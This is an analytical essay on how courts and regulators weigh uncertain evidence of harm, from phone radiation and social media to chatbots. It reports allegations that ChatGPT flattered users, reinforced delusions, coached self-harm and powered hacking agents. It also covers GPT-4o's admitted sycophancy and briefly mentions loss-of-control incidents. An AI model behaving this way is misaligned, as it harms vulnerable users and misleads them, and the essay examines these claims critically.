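To decide whether an exposure caused a particular plaintiff's disease (specific causation), some courts look for a study in which the exposure more than doubles the risk. If an exposure triples the risk, two of every three cases among exposed people would not have happened without it, so it probably caused any given case. In the Interphone study of phone users, the tenth who used their phones most had about 40% higher odds of glioma, a type of brain tumour. Even if phones caused all of that increase, they would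 account for only 0.4 of every 1.4 cases among these users, or about 29%. Under this test, a heavy user with glioma would lose unless other evidence specific to her case pointed to the phone.

### The phone tumour suits

Christopher Newman, a neurologist in Baltimore, sued Motorola and other companies in August 2000 over his brain cancer. He had used a mobile phone for an estimated 343 hours in five and a half years, about ten minutes a day, and said he held it to the side where the tumour grew, according to Fox News' *Cell Phone Suit Gets Bad Reception*. The heaviest users in the Interphone study had spent at least 1,640 hours on calls.

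Newman's main witness was Lennart Hardell, a Swedish epidemiologist who had reported a link between phones and tumours. Judge Catherine Blake excluded his testimony after a five-day hearing in 2002. Hardell's 1999 study had found no overall increase in brain tumours among phone users, and the companies' experts described his 2001 study as a faulty attempt to recast the same results. The Fourth Circuit upheld Blake's decision in *Newman v. Motorola, Inc.* (2003), which left nine similar suits in Baltimore in doubt, RCR Wireless reported.

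A second case took more than two decades. Michael Murray, a 34-year-old technician, developed a glioma after testing phones for Motorola and sued in Washington, D.C., in November 2001, according to Microwave News' *All Plaintiff Experts Barred in Cell Phone Brain Tumor Lawsuits*. His became the lead case of 13. The local courts still used the "general acceptance" test, and after four weeks of hearings Judge Frederick Weisberg ruled in 2014 that some of the experts could testify, though he expected most or all of them to fail under Rule 702. According to the American Medical Association's summary, he saw isolated data suggesting a link, but too little for any scientist to give a firm opinion on causation.

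The companies appealed, and the D.C. Court of Appeals adopted Rule 702 (Fisher, 2016). Judge Alfred Irving excluded all the plaintiffs' experts in April 2023. The Court of Appeals has since affirmed his ruling and the judgment for the companies, according to Justia's *Murray v. Motorola, Inc.* Because the judges addressed general causation first, no jury considered what had caused Murray's own tumour.

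The court found that these experts had not reliably drawn their conclusion from the studies, which is a fair judgement when the evidence is this mixed. It did not find that phones are safe. But it also refused to let the plaintiffs add new experts and struck out parts of their updated reports. A case that lasts 20 years can therefore be decided on partly outdated science.

### Why the social-media experts got through

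The lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health had a different result. Many are in California's state courts, which have their own test for expert testimony. Judges there exclude speculation and opinions that the data cannot support, but they are not allowed to choose between competing experts.

In *Social Media Cases* (2025), the Los Angeles Superior Court relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, a 2024 appeal about a railway worker who died of lymphoma after years of exposure to diesel exhaust. The trial judge had excluded the experts for the worker's son because no study stated that diesel exhaust causes this cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may infer a cause from inconclusive data even when the International Agency for Research on Cancer has not.

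This is a generous standard. One expert in *Garner* estimated that diesel exhaust exposure like the man's would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers per million people. About 20,000 Americans per million develop his type of lymphoma anyway. Even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma of this type, diesel exhaust would account for fewer than one in six cases among people with his exposure. The expert still concluded that the exhaust was more likely than not a cause of his lymphoma.

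Even California courts exclude some expert testimony on disputed science. In 2023 another appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. He had relied on one unexpected result from one trial and admitted that it could have been due to chance.

In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation to testify against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Bronstad (2025), in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*, reports that the eleventh, a Danish psychologist, had given no methodology and done no research. The companies also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kuhl held that they could still be liable for negligent design if that design was a substantial factor in a plaintiff's injury.

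Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees a parallel set of cases, admitted much of the plaintiffs' expert testimony under Rule 702. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that she also barred three opinions by two defence experts from the first of her trials, which left the companies unable to present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), written by defence lawyers, argues that she let jurors decide questions that the rule's 2023 amendment assigns to the judge. The lawyers read the amendment correctly, but that doesn't settle whether the plaintiffs' experts were unreliable.

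### What the juries decided

TikTok and Snap settled before the first Los Angeles trial, and on 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts keep rejecting the idea of addiction behind such verdicts. The jury's finding concerns one woman, so it can't establish how often social media harms teenagers.

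State governments instead accused Meta of deceiving the public. Meta replied that no diagnostic manual lists "social media addiction", so its executives could not have lied when they denied that its products were addictive. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The executives had spoken in general terms, and a jury could take them to mean that Meta did not design its platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively. The states therefore did not need a recognised diagnosis, but they still had to show that the denials were false or misleading. The judge left the question of whether social media addiction exists for trial.

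The trial did not get that far because Meta agreed to a settlement covering 48 states in the second week, in August 2026. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to change its platforms.

New Mexico, which stayed out of the settlement, has won twice. In a case about children's safety, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge added $567 million. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. That came to about $219 billion before the judge reduced it. A penalty calculated this way depends on the number of violations and may have little to do with how much harm anyone suffered.

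### The suits against OpenAI

Families began suing chatbot companies before the states did. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

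In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, and alleged that both had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

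The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing and of creating AI agents that hacked other companies, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI says that no system can be perfect, that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

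How much science the plaintiffs need depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Is general causation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence or wrongful death | Careless conduct caused the injury | Yes |
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous | Not to show the defect, but usually to win damages for an injury |
| Unfair practice, brought by a state | The practice harmed consumers or was likely to, under many state laws | Some evidence of harm, but not proof of one person's illness |
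| Deception, brought by a state | A statement was false or misleading, and in some states that the company knew it | No, unless the statement denied the harm |

An allegation that OpenAI overstated its safety testing is the easiest to prove when the science is weak, because the evidence is in the company's own records. Courts have more difficulty testing a statement that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, because they have to decide what "safe" means and whether the product met that standard.

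General causation is also less of an obstacle in a suicide case than it was for Murray. Few people doubt that words can influence someone in distress, and a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote. It is harder to establish whether the person would have died anyway. Plaintiffs who claim that long use of chatbots causes depression or psychosis are closer to Murray's position, because they need population studies, which are still scarce.

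### When may a government require a warning?

A warning can be worth having even when the probability of harm is too low to justify a ban. But in the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company say something, even on a label.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. If a notice doesn't meet these conditions, courts apply a stricter test, and the government must show that the notice directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

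From 2015, Berkeley, California, required shops to give customers a notice about phones. It said that the federal government sets exposure guidelines, and that if customers carried a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra, "you may exceed the federal guidelines for exposure to RF radiation". CTIA, the wireless industry's association, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the notice in 2017 and again in 2019. The majority held that each sentence was true, because manufacturers test phones at a small distance from the body. Judge Michelle Friedland objected that customers would take the notice as a whole to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, which Berkeley had not tried to prove.

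Berkeley eventually lost on other grounds. In 2020 a district judge held that federal law preempted the notice, after the FCC argued that the notice would mislead people about phones that met federal limits. A year later, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC over those limits.

The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), where it rejected California's required cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller. California required the warning because IARC had classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", but the US Environmental Protection Agency and many other regulators considered it unlikely to cause cancer. The majority also rejected a longer version California offered, which described both views, because it still conveyed the disputed message that glyphosate is dangerous. IARC's finding was about a hazard, but shoppers would read the label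 as a statement about their own risk.

The two results are compatible because Berkeley's notice reported what the federal guidelines say, while California's warning took a side on whether a chemical causes cancer. But *Wheat Growers* can have the odd effect of making a product restriction easier to defend than a milder measure like a warning label. If the governing statute allows it, a regulator can restrict a product on evidence that may be too contested to support a required label.

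### Warnings on chatbots and social media

A reminder that a chatbot is not a person passes the test easily. Since January 2026, California has required companies to give this reminder when a companion chatbot, designed for social or emotional conversation, might make a reasonable user think it is a person. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must repeat the reminder every three hours and suggest a break. Companies must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That statement is easier to challenge because it is partly a judgement, but it is so mild that few experts would dispute it.

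Health warnings on social media are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Another California law, signed in October 2025, requires a daily warning to minors from January 2027. The warning cites the US Surgeon General's view that social media is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe for young users. The attribution is accurate, but after *Wheat Growers* that may not be enough to uphold a warning if experts dispute its overall message. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring notices about social media's effects on young people.

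The New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to put warnings on its platforms, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). That order has a stronger basis than a general law because it followed a trial about Meta's own conduct.

Legislators could also ask for narrower statements on labels. In a 2023 presentation quoted in Gonzalez Rogers's order, Instagram reported that 56% of the teenagers it surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. A label with this figure and its source would give parents useful information without claiming that Instagram causes any illness. Meta would find it hard to call its own survey result untrue, though it might argue that the figure is misleading out of context.

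### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

The public knows about that survey because of a lawsuit. Plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents and question its executives under oath, and Gonzalez Rogers would not keep documents secret just because Meta called them confidential. The documents show that each week millions of teenagers use Meta's platforms between midnight and 4 a.m. In a deposition, Mark Zuckerberg agreed that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. Few outside researchers could have learned either fact.

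These documents are better evidence of what Meta knew than of what its products do. One employee wrote that "IG is a drug". That is relevant to whether executives heard such concerns, but it is only an opinion about Instagram's effects. Lawyers also select the most damaging documents from a very large number, so the ones they cite may not be representative.

The evidence arrives slowly. The states sued Meta in 2023, and Gonzalez Rogers issued her order nearly three years later. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months before the eight states sued, but their allegations may all concern earlier versions. The states doubt that the teenage version is safer, and the campaign group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended. OpenAI will probably have replaced the product again by the time a jury hears the case.

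Settlements often end cases before a verdict. The states' trial against Meta ended before Zuckerberg was likely to testify, so jurors never weighed the experts against each other. The states got changes to the platforms sooner than an appeal would have allowed, but the settlement did not resolve the dispute over addiction.

Lawsuits can also discourage research, because a prosecutor may later read a company's survey of teenagers to a jury. A company can avoid that risk by not doing the survey, but then plaintiffs have no study to obtain. If legislators want to know how chatbots affect their users, they will have to require companies to study the effects.

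## How do industries, campaigners and politicians distort the use of evidence?

A company that studies its own product has an interest in what the study finds. If officials rely on that study, the company gains influence over them without bribery or lies. *Regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, often happens through the evidence that officials get to see. Campaigners and politicians distort evidence too, usually by overstating the evidence for a danger.

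### Who pays for the research

In *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006) checked whether studies of phone radiation had different results when phone companies paid for them. They gathered 59 experiments in which researchers exposed volunteers to radio waves and measured outcomes such as brain waves, hormones, mental performance and symptoms. For each study, they recorded who had paid and whether it reported at least one statistically significant effect.

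| Who paid | Studies | Reported a significant effect | Median number of outcomes | Blinded both volunteers and assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) | 17.5 | 1 |
| Public agencies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) | 10 | 3 |
| Both | 14 | 10 (71%) | 16 | 8 |
| Not stated | 22 | 17 (77%) | 7 | 3 |

Studies funded by industry alone had 0.11 times the odds of reporting an effect compared with studies funded by public agencies or charities (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.78). Differences in design and quality did not explain the gap, although the reviewers could adjust for only one difference at a time because there were so few studies. The gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they counted only the results in the studies' abstracts.

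None of this shows which group was closer to the truth. A study that tests 10 independent outcomes has a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if phones do nothing. With 17 or 18 outcomes, the chance is about 60%. By that rough standard, the industry's studies reported significant results less often than chance would produce, and publicly funded studies did so more often. Outcomes within one experiment usually overlap, which lowers both percentages and makes the industry's low rate less surprising. The publicly funded studies may have picked up real but harmless changes in brain waves, or their authors may have been readier to publish positive results. Huss and colleagues suggest that researchers with an environmentalist agenda may find it easier to get public money. They also left out one study because its funder sold devices that block radiation and so would have profited from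 evidence of harm.

Studies with mixed funding were the best designed, which suggests that industry money does less damage when the company doesn't control the work. The Interphone study of brain tumours tried to prevent such control. Two phone industry associations paid part of the cost through the International Union Against Cancer, under agreements that guaranteed the researchers' independence. *Mobile phones and head tumours* reports that funders could learn the results no more than seven days before publication, but that several of the researchers also took money from phone companies in their own countries. Interphone still reported higher risks among the heaviest callers, a finding unfavourable to its industry funders.

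Industry money is also common in AI research. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. They also cite a 2020 study which found that most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. These figures show close ties between the industry and researchers, but showing that the money changes results would take a comparison like the one for phones.

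### Doubt as a strategy

In the early 1950s, experiments produced tumours in mice painted with cigarette tar. After these results, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York in December 1953 and sought help from a public relations firm. The next month they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would pay for research into smoking and health. For decades, their spokesmen said the case against cigarettes was unproven and needed more study.

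Tobacco companies' internal papers, which came out through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s, show that they deliberately spread doubt about the harms of smoking. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with what the public already knew. The company's chief lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine is addictive, but the industry denied this in public for another 30 years. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the companies had defrauded the public. Without the internal papers, it would have been much harder to tell the companies' demands for more proof from honest scepticism.

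Casper and colleagues see the same tactic in the debate over AI. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. In the third, members of Congress argued in 2024 that current evidence did not justify the precautions in a California AI bill.

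The quotations sound alike, but any sincere request for evidence would sound the same. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the fears behind the California bill concerned disasters that had not happened. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions about the whole group from a few quotations.

Casper and colleagues have a firmer complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which asked for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of its 17 authors had business interests that it did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not say what they were. Readers should have had that information, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.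 Casper and colleagues produce no internal document showing that a company planned the article or any wider campaign of doubt, so manufactured doubt remains an allegation in the case of AI.

### Who holds the data

Selective disclosure is better documented. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They add that developers generally published their code, models and methods before 2020 but have since become much more selective.

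A company may have good reasons for secrecy, because publishing details can help competitors or people who want to misuse the system. Secrecy has the same effect on regulators whatever the motive. Outside researchers can buy a phone and measure its radiation, but they can't reconstruct why a chatbot behaved as it did if the developer withholds the records. By withholding them, a company can prevent others from collecting evidence of harm that it would otherwise have to dispute.

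### Who chooses the experts

Most countries base their radio-wave limits on guidelines from ICNIRP, which elects its own members. PSGRNZ, a New Zealand group that criticises the limits, calls it a "private, self-selecting" organisation. In 2022 two Norwegian critics, Else Nordhagen and Einar Flydal, reported that most of the reviews ICNIRP had cited in support of its 2020 guidelines came from a small network of co-authors centred on ICNIRP members.

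ICNIRP answers that it takes no money from industry, bars industry employees from membership and publishes its members' declarations of interest. National radiation protection societies can nominate candidates, and anyone may comment on draft guidelines. These rules are a reasonable answer to the charge that phone companies control the commission, but not to the charge that people who choose their own successors tend to choose people who agree with them. A group like that could keep a mistaken view for decades without industry influence.

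Other bodies have also found the evidence of harm below the limits to be weak, which supports ICNIRP's position. But their agreement counts for less because the bodies are not fully separate. Ken Karipidis, who worked on the WHO's review of human cancer studies, is also a member of ICNIRP.

The committees that write technical standards for AI are more open to industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Their membership alone doesn't show that they weakened a particular standard. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024, and most named agenda-setting and lobbying as ways industry gains influence. The experts gave informed opinions about regulatory capture but didn't trace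 any specific rule to a company's pressure.

### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics accuse the leading AI companies of the opposite tactic, promoting fear so that governments will adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that year Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory, said that big companies were stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025.

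Regulation can give large companies an advantage over smaller competitors, because a fixed compliance cost takes up less of their revenue. If safety tests cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on testing, while one with revenue of $10 million would spend half. Established firms in other industries have supported regulation for this reason.

The companies' lobbying doesn't fit very well with the theory that they want regulation in order to burden small rivals. OpenAI pressed EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, and in 2024 it opposed the California bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company trying to burden small rivals would have little reason to oppose a rule that exempted them. Anthropic did support a later California law, but that law puts its heaviest duties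 on the largest developers, including Anthropic. The theory could still be true of particular proposals, such as licensing, and nobody has produced internal documents that would settle it.

Proof of a selfish motive does not settle whether a danger is real. A company can exaggerate a real risk, and tobacco companies could have been right by accident when they denied that smoking was harmful. A regulator does better to ask what evidence remains without everything that interested parties produced.

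### How alarm spreads

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the critic of strong precaution, described how fear can grow without any new evidence. In what they called an *availability cascade*, people repeat a fear because it seems credible, and the repetition makes it seem more so. Someone who knows little about a chemical reasonably takes her neighbours' worry as a sign of danger, and the next person takes her worry the same way. If ten people repeat a claim, an eleventh may count them as ten independent witnesses, although nine of them only heard it from the first.

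Reputation adds to the effect because, once a fear is common, a politician who doubts it looks callous. Doubters therefore keep quiet, and the agreement looks more complete than it is. Kuran and Sunstein also described *availability entrepreneurs*, activists or companies that deliberately start cascades by publicising vivid cases. Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s led the government to move hundreds of families and helped bring about a costly national clean-up law, although the evidence of illness was weak.

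A true belief can spread in the same way, so finding a cascade doesn't prove that a fear is false. Love Canal's residents, for example, did live beside thousands of tons of toxic waste. But the theory shows that the number of worried people is poor evidence of danger, because their opinions are not independent.

The mast fires of 2020 are a clearer case of panic. That spring a rumour spread that 5G masts caused Covid-19 or helped to transmit it, and several celebrities passed it on. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that about half of online adults had come across such claims. By early May arsonists and vandals in Britain had attacked more than 70 masts, including some that didn't carry 5G and one that served a temporary hospital in Birmingham. No study, including those that critics of the limits rely on, gave any reason to think that radio waves could cause a viral infection.

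### Can precaution make people more afraid?

Governments sometimes adopt precautions partly to reassure people. In 2005 Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz ran two experiments to test whether this works. Participants read a short text about mobile phones and masts, and some versions also described precautionary measures, such as stricter limits or special protection for places like schools. Participants who read about the precautions rated the risk higher and did not trust the authorities more.

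People who see a government take action may reasonably infer that officials know of a danger. A regulator may adopt a cheap rule because she thinks there is a 10% chance of harm, but someone who sees only the rule may think the chance is much higher.

The effect seems to be smaller than the first experiments suggested. Wiedemann, Schütz and others repeated the test in nine countries and in 2013 reported only partial support for the effect, with weaker results that varied by country. They still found no sign that precaution reassures people.

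Fear can also produce symptoms. Michael Witthöft and James Rubin showed 147 volunteers either a television report on the dangers of Wi-Fi or an unrelated film, then told them they were being exposed to a Wi-Fi signal. There was no signal, but more than half reported symptoms. Among volunteers who were already anxious, those who had seen the Wi-Fi report reported more symptoms.

A regulator can count this harm as part of the cost of a rule. In the earlier example, where a rule costs 1 and would avert 5 in harm, adding 0.5 for anxiety raises the threshold from 20% to 30%. But she should estimate the anxiety rather than just assert it, because an industry that opposes a warning can always say it would frighten people.

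### The American review of 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. took sides on phone radiation long before he became US health secretary. He chaired Children's Health Defense, one of the challengers in the 2021 case against the FCC, and was among the lawyers on the challengers' brief. Fierce Network's *Old cell phone fears surface amid new Washington fight* reports that he also represented people who blamed their brain tumours on phones. In 2023 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "tens of thousands of studies" show "horrendous danger" from Wi-Fi. *HHS Says It Will Start Study on Cellphone Radiation* (Stieber, 2026) reports that, after taking office, he said on Fox that phone radiation had been shown to cause neurological damage in children, "and even cancer".

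In May 2025 the presidential "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission, which Kennedy led, briefly mentioned wireless radiation in a report on children's health. A campaign email, *The May MAHA report mentioned wireless radiation*, urged supporters to demand more in the next version. It listed learning delays, weakened immunity and long-term cancer risk as though scientists had established them all. The commission's strategy report later that year proposed a federal study of electromagnetic radiation. It is unclear whether the emails influenced the proposal, since Kennedy was already concerned about wireless radiation.

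On 15 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FDA, part of Kennedy's department, had quietly removed web pages saying that phones aren't dangerous, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026). A spokesman said the pages contained "old conclusions" and that the department was starting a study to find gaps in knowledge, including on new technologies. The department did not say who would carry out the study. The next day Kennedy told USA Today he was "very concerned" about radiation.

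The government was now giving the public different answers. The National Cancer Institute, also part of the department, still said that the evidence suggests phones don't cause cancer, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that more research was needed. Broadband Breakfast noticed that the FCC's website still sent readers to the FDA pages that no longer existed.

Scientists objected that nothing had changed to justify the removal. The administration offered no new evidence, according to Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., shifts focus to questioning whether cell phones are safe*. In Compliance's *U.S. HHS to Investigate Cellphone Radiation* quotes Elizabeth Platz, a cancer epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, who pointed to large studies that found no link with cancer. The industry association CTIA cited the consensus of international experts.

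The bioengineer Kenneth Foster saw stronger evidence that heavy use of phones and screens affects people's thinking, an effect unrelated to radio waves. Kennedy has mixed the two concerns by praising school phone bans while warning about radiation. KSL's *Health Department to launch study on cellphone radiation, spokesman says* reports that 22 states had restricted phones in schools by 2025. Those restrictions are not evidence for the claim about radiation, though a listener could easily think they are.

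At a Children's Health Defense conference on 17 September, Kennedy announced a request for evidence and promised to look into "chemtrails", the supposed spraying of chemicals from aircraft. The formal notice appeared on 21 September and gave the public 30 days to reply. According to J News Network's *Federal comment period on electromagnetic fields, wireless radiation exposure closes Oct. 21* (2026), the department asked about exposure below the current limits, exposure from several devices at once, and whether tests reflect how people use their phones. It also asked whether the limits protect children, pregnant women, older people and workers. People who believed that a device had harmed them could describe the source and length of their exposure, their symptoms, and whether they felt better after reducing the exposure.

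Officials and companies replied, as well as individuals. The Washington State Department of Health's *Federal Rulemaking* lists that agency's own comments. Targeted News Service reported that an association of smaller phone carriers urged the department to coordinate with the FCC.

In *Break Out the Tin Foil Hats*, the vaccine scientist Paul Offit (2026) argues that 5G can't cause cancer because its radiation is too weak to damage DNA, and dismisses Kennedy's concern as one more conspiracy theory. He is right that the claim about chemtrails has no basis, but his argument from physics goes too far, because some agents cause cancer without damaging DNA directly. The better reason to doubt that 5G causes cancer is that large studies of people have not found the tumours we would expect if it did.

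The request does not change any limits. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who now advises investors, expected courts to overturn any costly new rule from Kennedy's department, given the evidence so far. He thought the larger effect would be on public opinion, which could make it harder to get local approval for masts. Someone printed Kennedy's USA Today interview within two days of the first report, and the printout was later included in a comment filed with the Town of Yorktown (2026) in New York State.

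### When is it right to reopen a question?

A government has good reason to reopen a question when new evidence appears or when it finds a flaw in how it reached the old answer. Kennedy's department offered no new evidence, but there was a flaw. One page that the FDA removed said that "the weight of scientific evidence" had not linked phone use with any health problems, almost the same sentence that the D.C. Circuit had criticised in 2021 because the FDA gave no reasons for it. Several of the department's questions, including those about children and phone testing, also match points that the court told the FCC to address.

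The department could have cited that ruling, left the page up marked as under review, and asked the FDA to publish its reasoning. Instead it withdrew the conclusion before starting the study meant to test it. Readers who noticed could easily take the page's removal as a finding of danger.

It also matters that Kennedy announced the radiation inquiry to a group that had campaigned for it. A month earlier, the same department had asked for comments on vaccine recommendations. The physician Jake Scott encouraged people to respond, but he told Mogensen (2026) that in an open process "the answers are not written before the questions are asked". Kennedy had already stated his view on radiation many times before he announced the inquiry.

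His past means that he should not judge the result, but it doesn't make the inquiry illegitimate, any more than a former industry lawyer's past would. The decision should go to people who have not already taken a side, using a method published in advance that allows for a reassuring result. The department already has a more ordinary route for research. In April another of its agencies, the National Institutes of Health, issued *Characterizing Interactions between Biology and Electromagnetic Radiation* (2026), which invited scientists to propose studies on how weak electromagnetic radiation affects the body. Such proposals go through the usual competition for grants.

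By the same standard, the FCC also acted politically, since it sells the right to use the airwaves and still hasn't given the explanation the court ordered. This gave Kennedy a real grievance to exploit.

### How open submissions can feed alarm

Inviting evidence from everyone is a natural way to guard against regulatory capture. A closed committee may overlook harms its members don't expect, and an agency that ignores serious submissions may lose in court.

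But an open request also brings in reports of coincidences. Suppose that 300 million Americans use wireless devices, that the devices are harmless, and that each year one user in 1,000 happens to develop unexplained headaches soon after getting a new phone or router. That is 300,000 people who could sincerely report harm. If 1% of them write in, the department will receive 3,000 accounts of harm from a harmless product. People who stayed well have no reason to write, so the file will contain nothing to correct the impression that the devices are harmful.

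Asking people whether their symptoms improved after they reduced their exposure to Wi-Fi does little to show whether Wi-Fi caused them. Someone who expects to feel better without Wi-Fi may well feel better, just as Witthöft and Rubin's volunteers felt worse when they thought it was on. Once people's accounts of their symptoms are public, journalists and campaigners can quote the most distressing ones, which may lead more people to link their own headaches to a router.

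Organised groups can add to the number of comments a regulator receives. Broadband Breakfast reported that the FCC received thousands of comments about wireless radiation while it considered overriding local rules on masts, and that many of the writers had used a template from Children's Health Defense. Companies can run letter-writing campaigns too. An official who reports 5,000 objections copied from one template makes a single argument sound like 5,000 pieces of evidence.

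An agency can avoid this by using personal accounts to decide what to test, rather than as proof. If many people report headaches near a certain kind of electricity meter, researchers can switch the signal on and off without telling those people and see whether the headaches start and stop with it.

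## How strong is the evidence for AI harms?

Much of the evidence that chatbots drive some people into delusion or self-harm also comes from personal accounts. Researchers have other kinds of evidence on three more suspected harms: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest survey of all four. It had more than 100 contributors. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full control over the content. It came out in February, and by December newer evidence had made parts of it outdated, especially on cyberattacks.

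| Suspected harm | Has it happened? | Best evidence on AI's part in it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion and self-harm among chatbot users | Yes, but it also happens without chatbots | Case reports and chat logs | Weak |
| Biological attack with AI's help | No publicly known case | A randomised trial of models from 2025 | Fairly reassuring about novices, but out of date |
| Cyberattack with AI's help | Yes, repeatedly | Investigations of real attacks | Strong that it happens, weak on how much AI adds |
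| Loss of control | Only limited incidents | Laboratory tests and a few incidents | Contested |

### Chatbots, delusion and self-harm

OpenAI published the best-known figures in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages are equal to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

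OpenAI's totals are alarming, but they can't show whether talking to ChatGPT made people better or worse. About 1.4% of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are planning suicide.

Case reports bear more directly on the question. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent to a support group's website, 95 about themselves and 90 about someone they knew. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

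The reports were often too brief to judge with confidence. The two clinicians who read each one disagreed 29% of the time on whether it described a delusion. The form for relatives and friends also asked directly whether the person had become isolated and whether the person had called the AI conscious, which may partly explain why isolation and belief in AI consciousness were among the most common findings.

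Morrin and colleagues say that their data cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it. About 27 per 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users they cite would have about 240,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, they would cause another 24,000 cases a year. That would be a serious harm, but 185 volunteered reports could look the same whether or not it was happening.

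Most of the 86 reports that gave a date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. This timing may be a clue to the cause, because in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. But chatbot use was also growing, and the support group began collecting reports in August, when people were most likely to write about recent harms.

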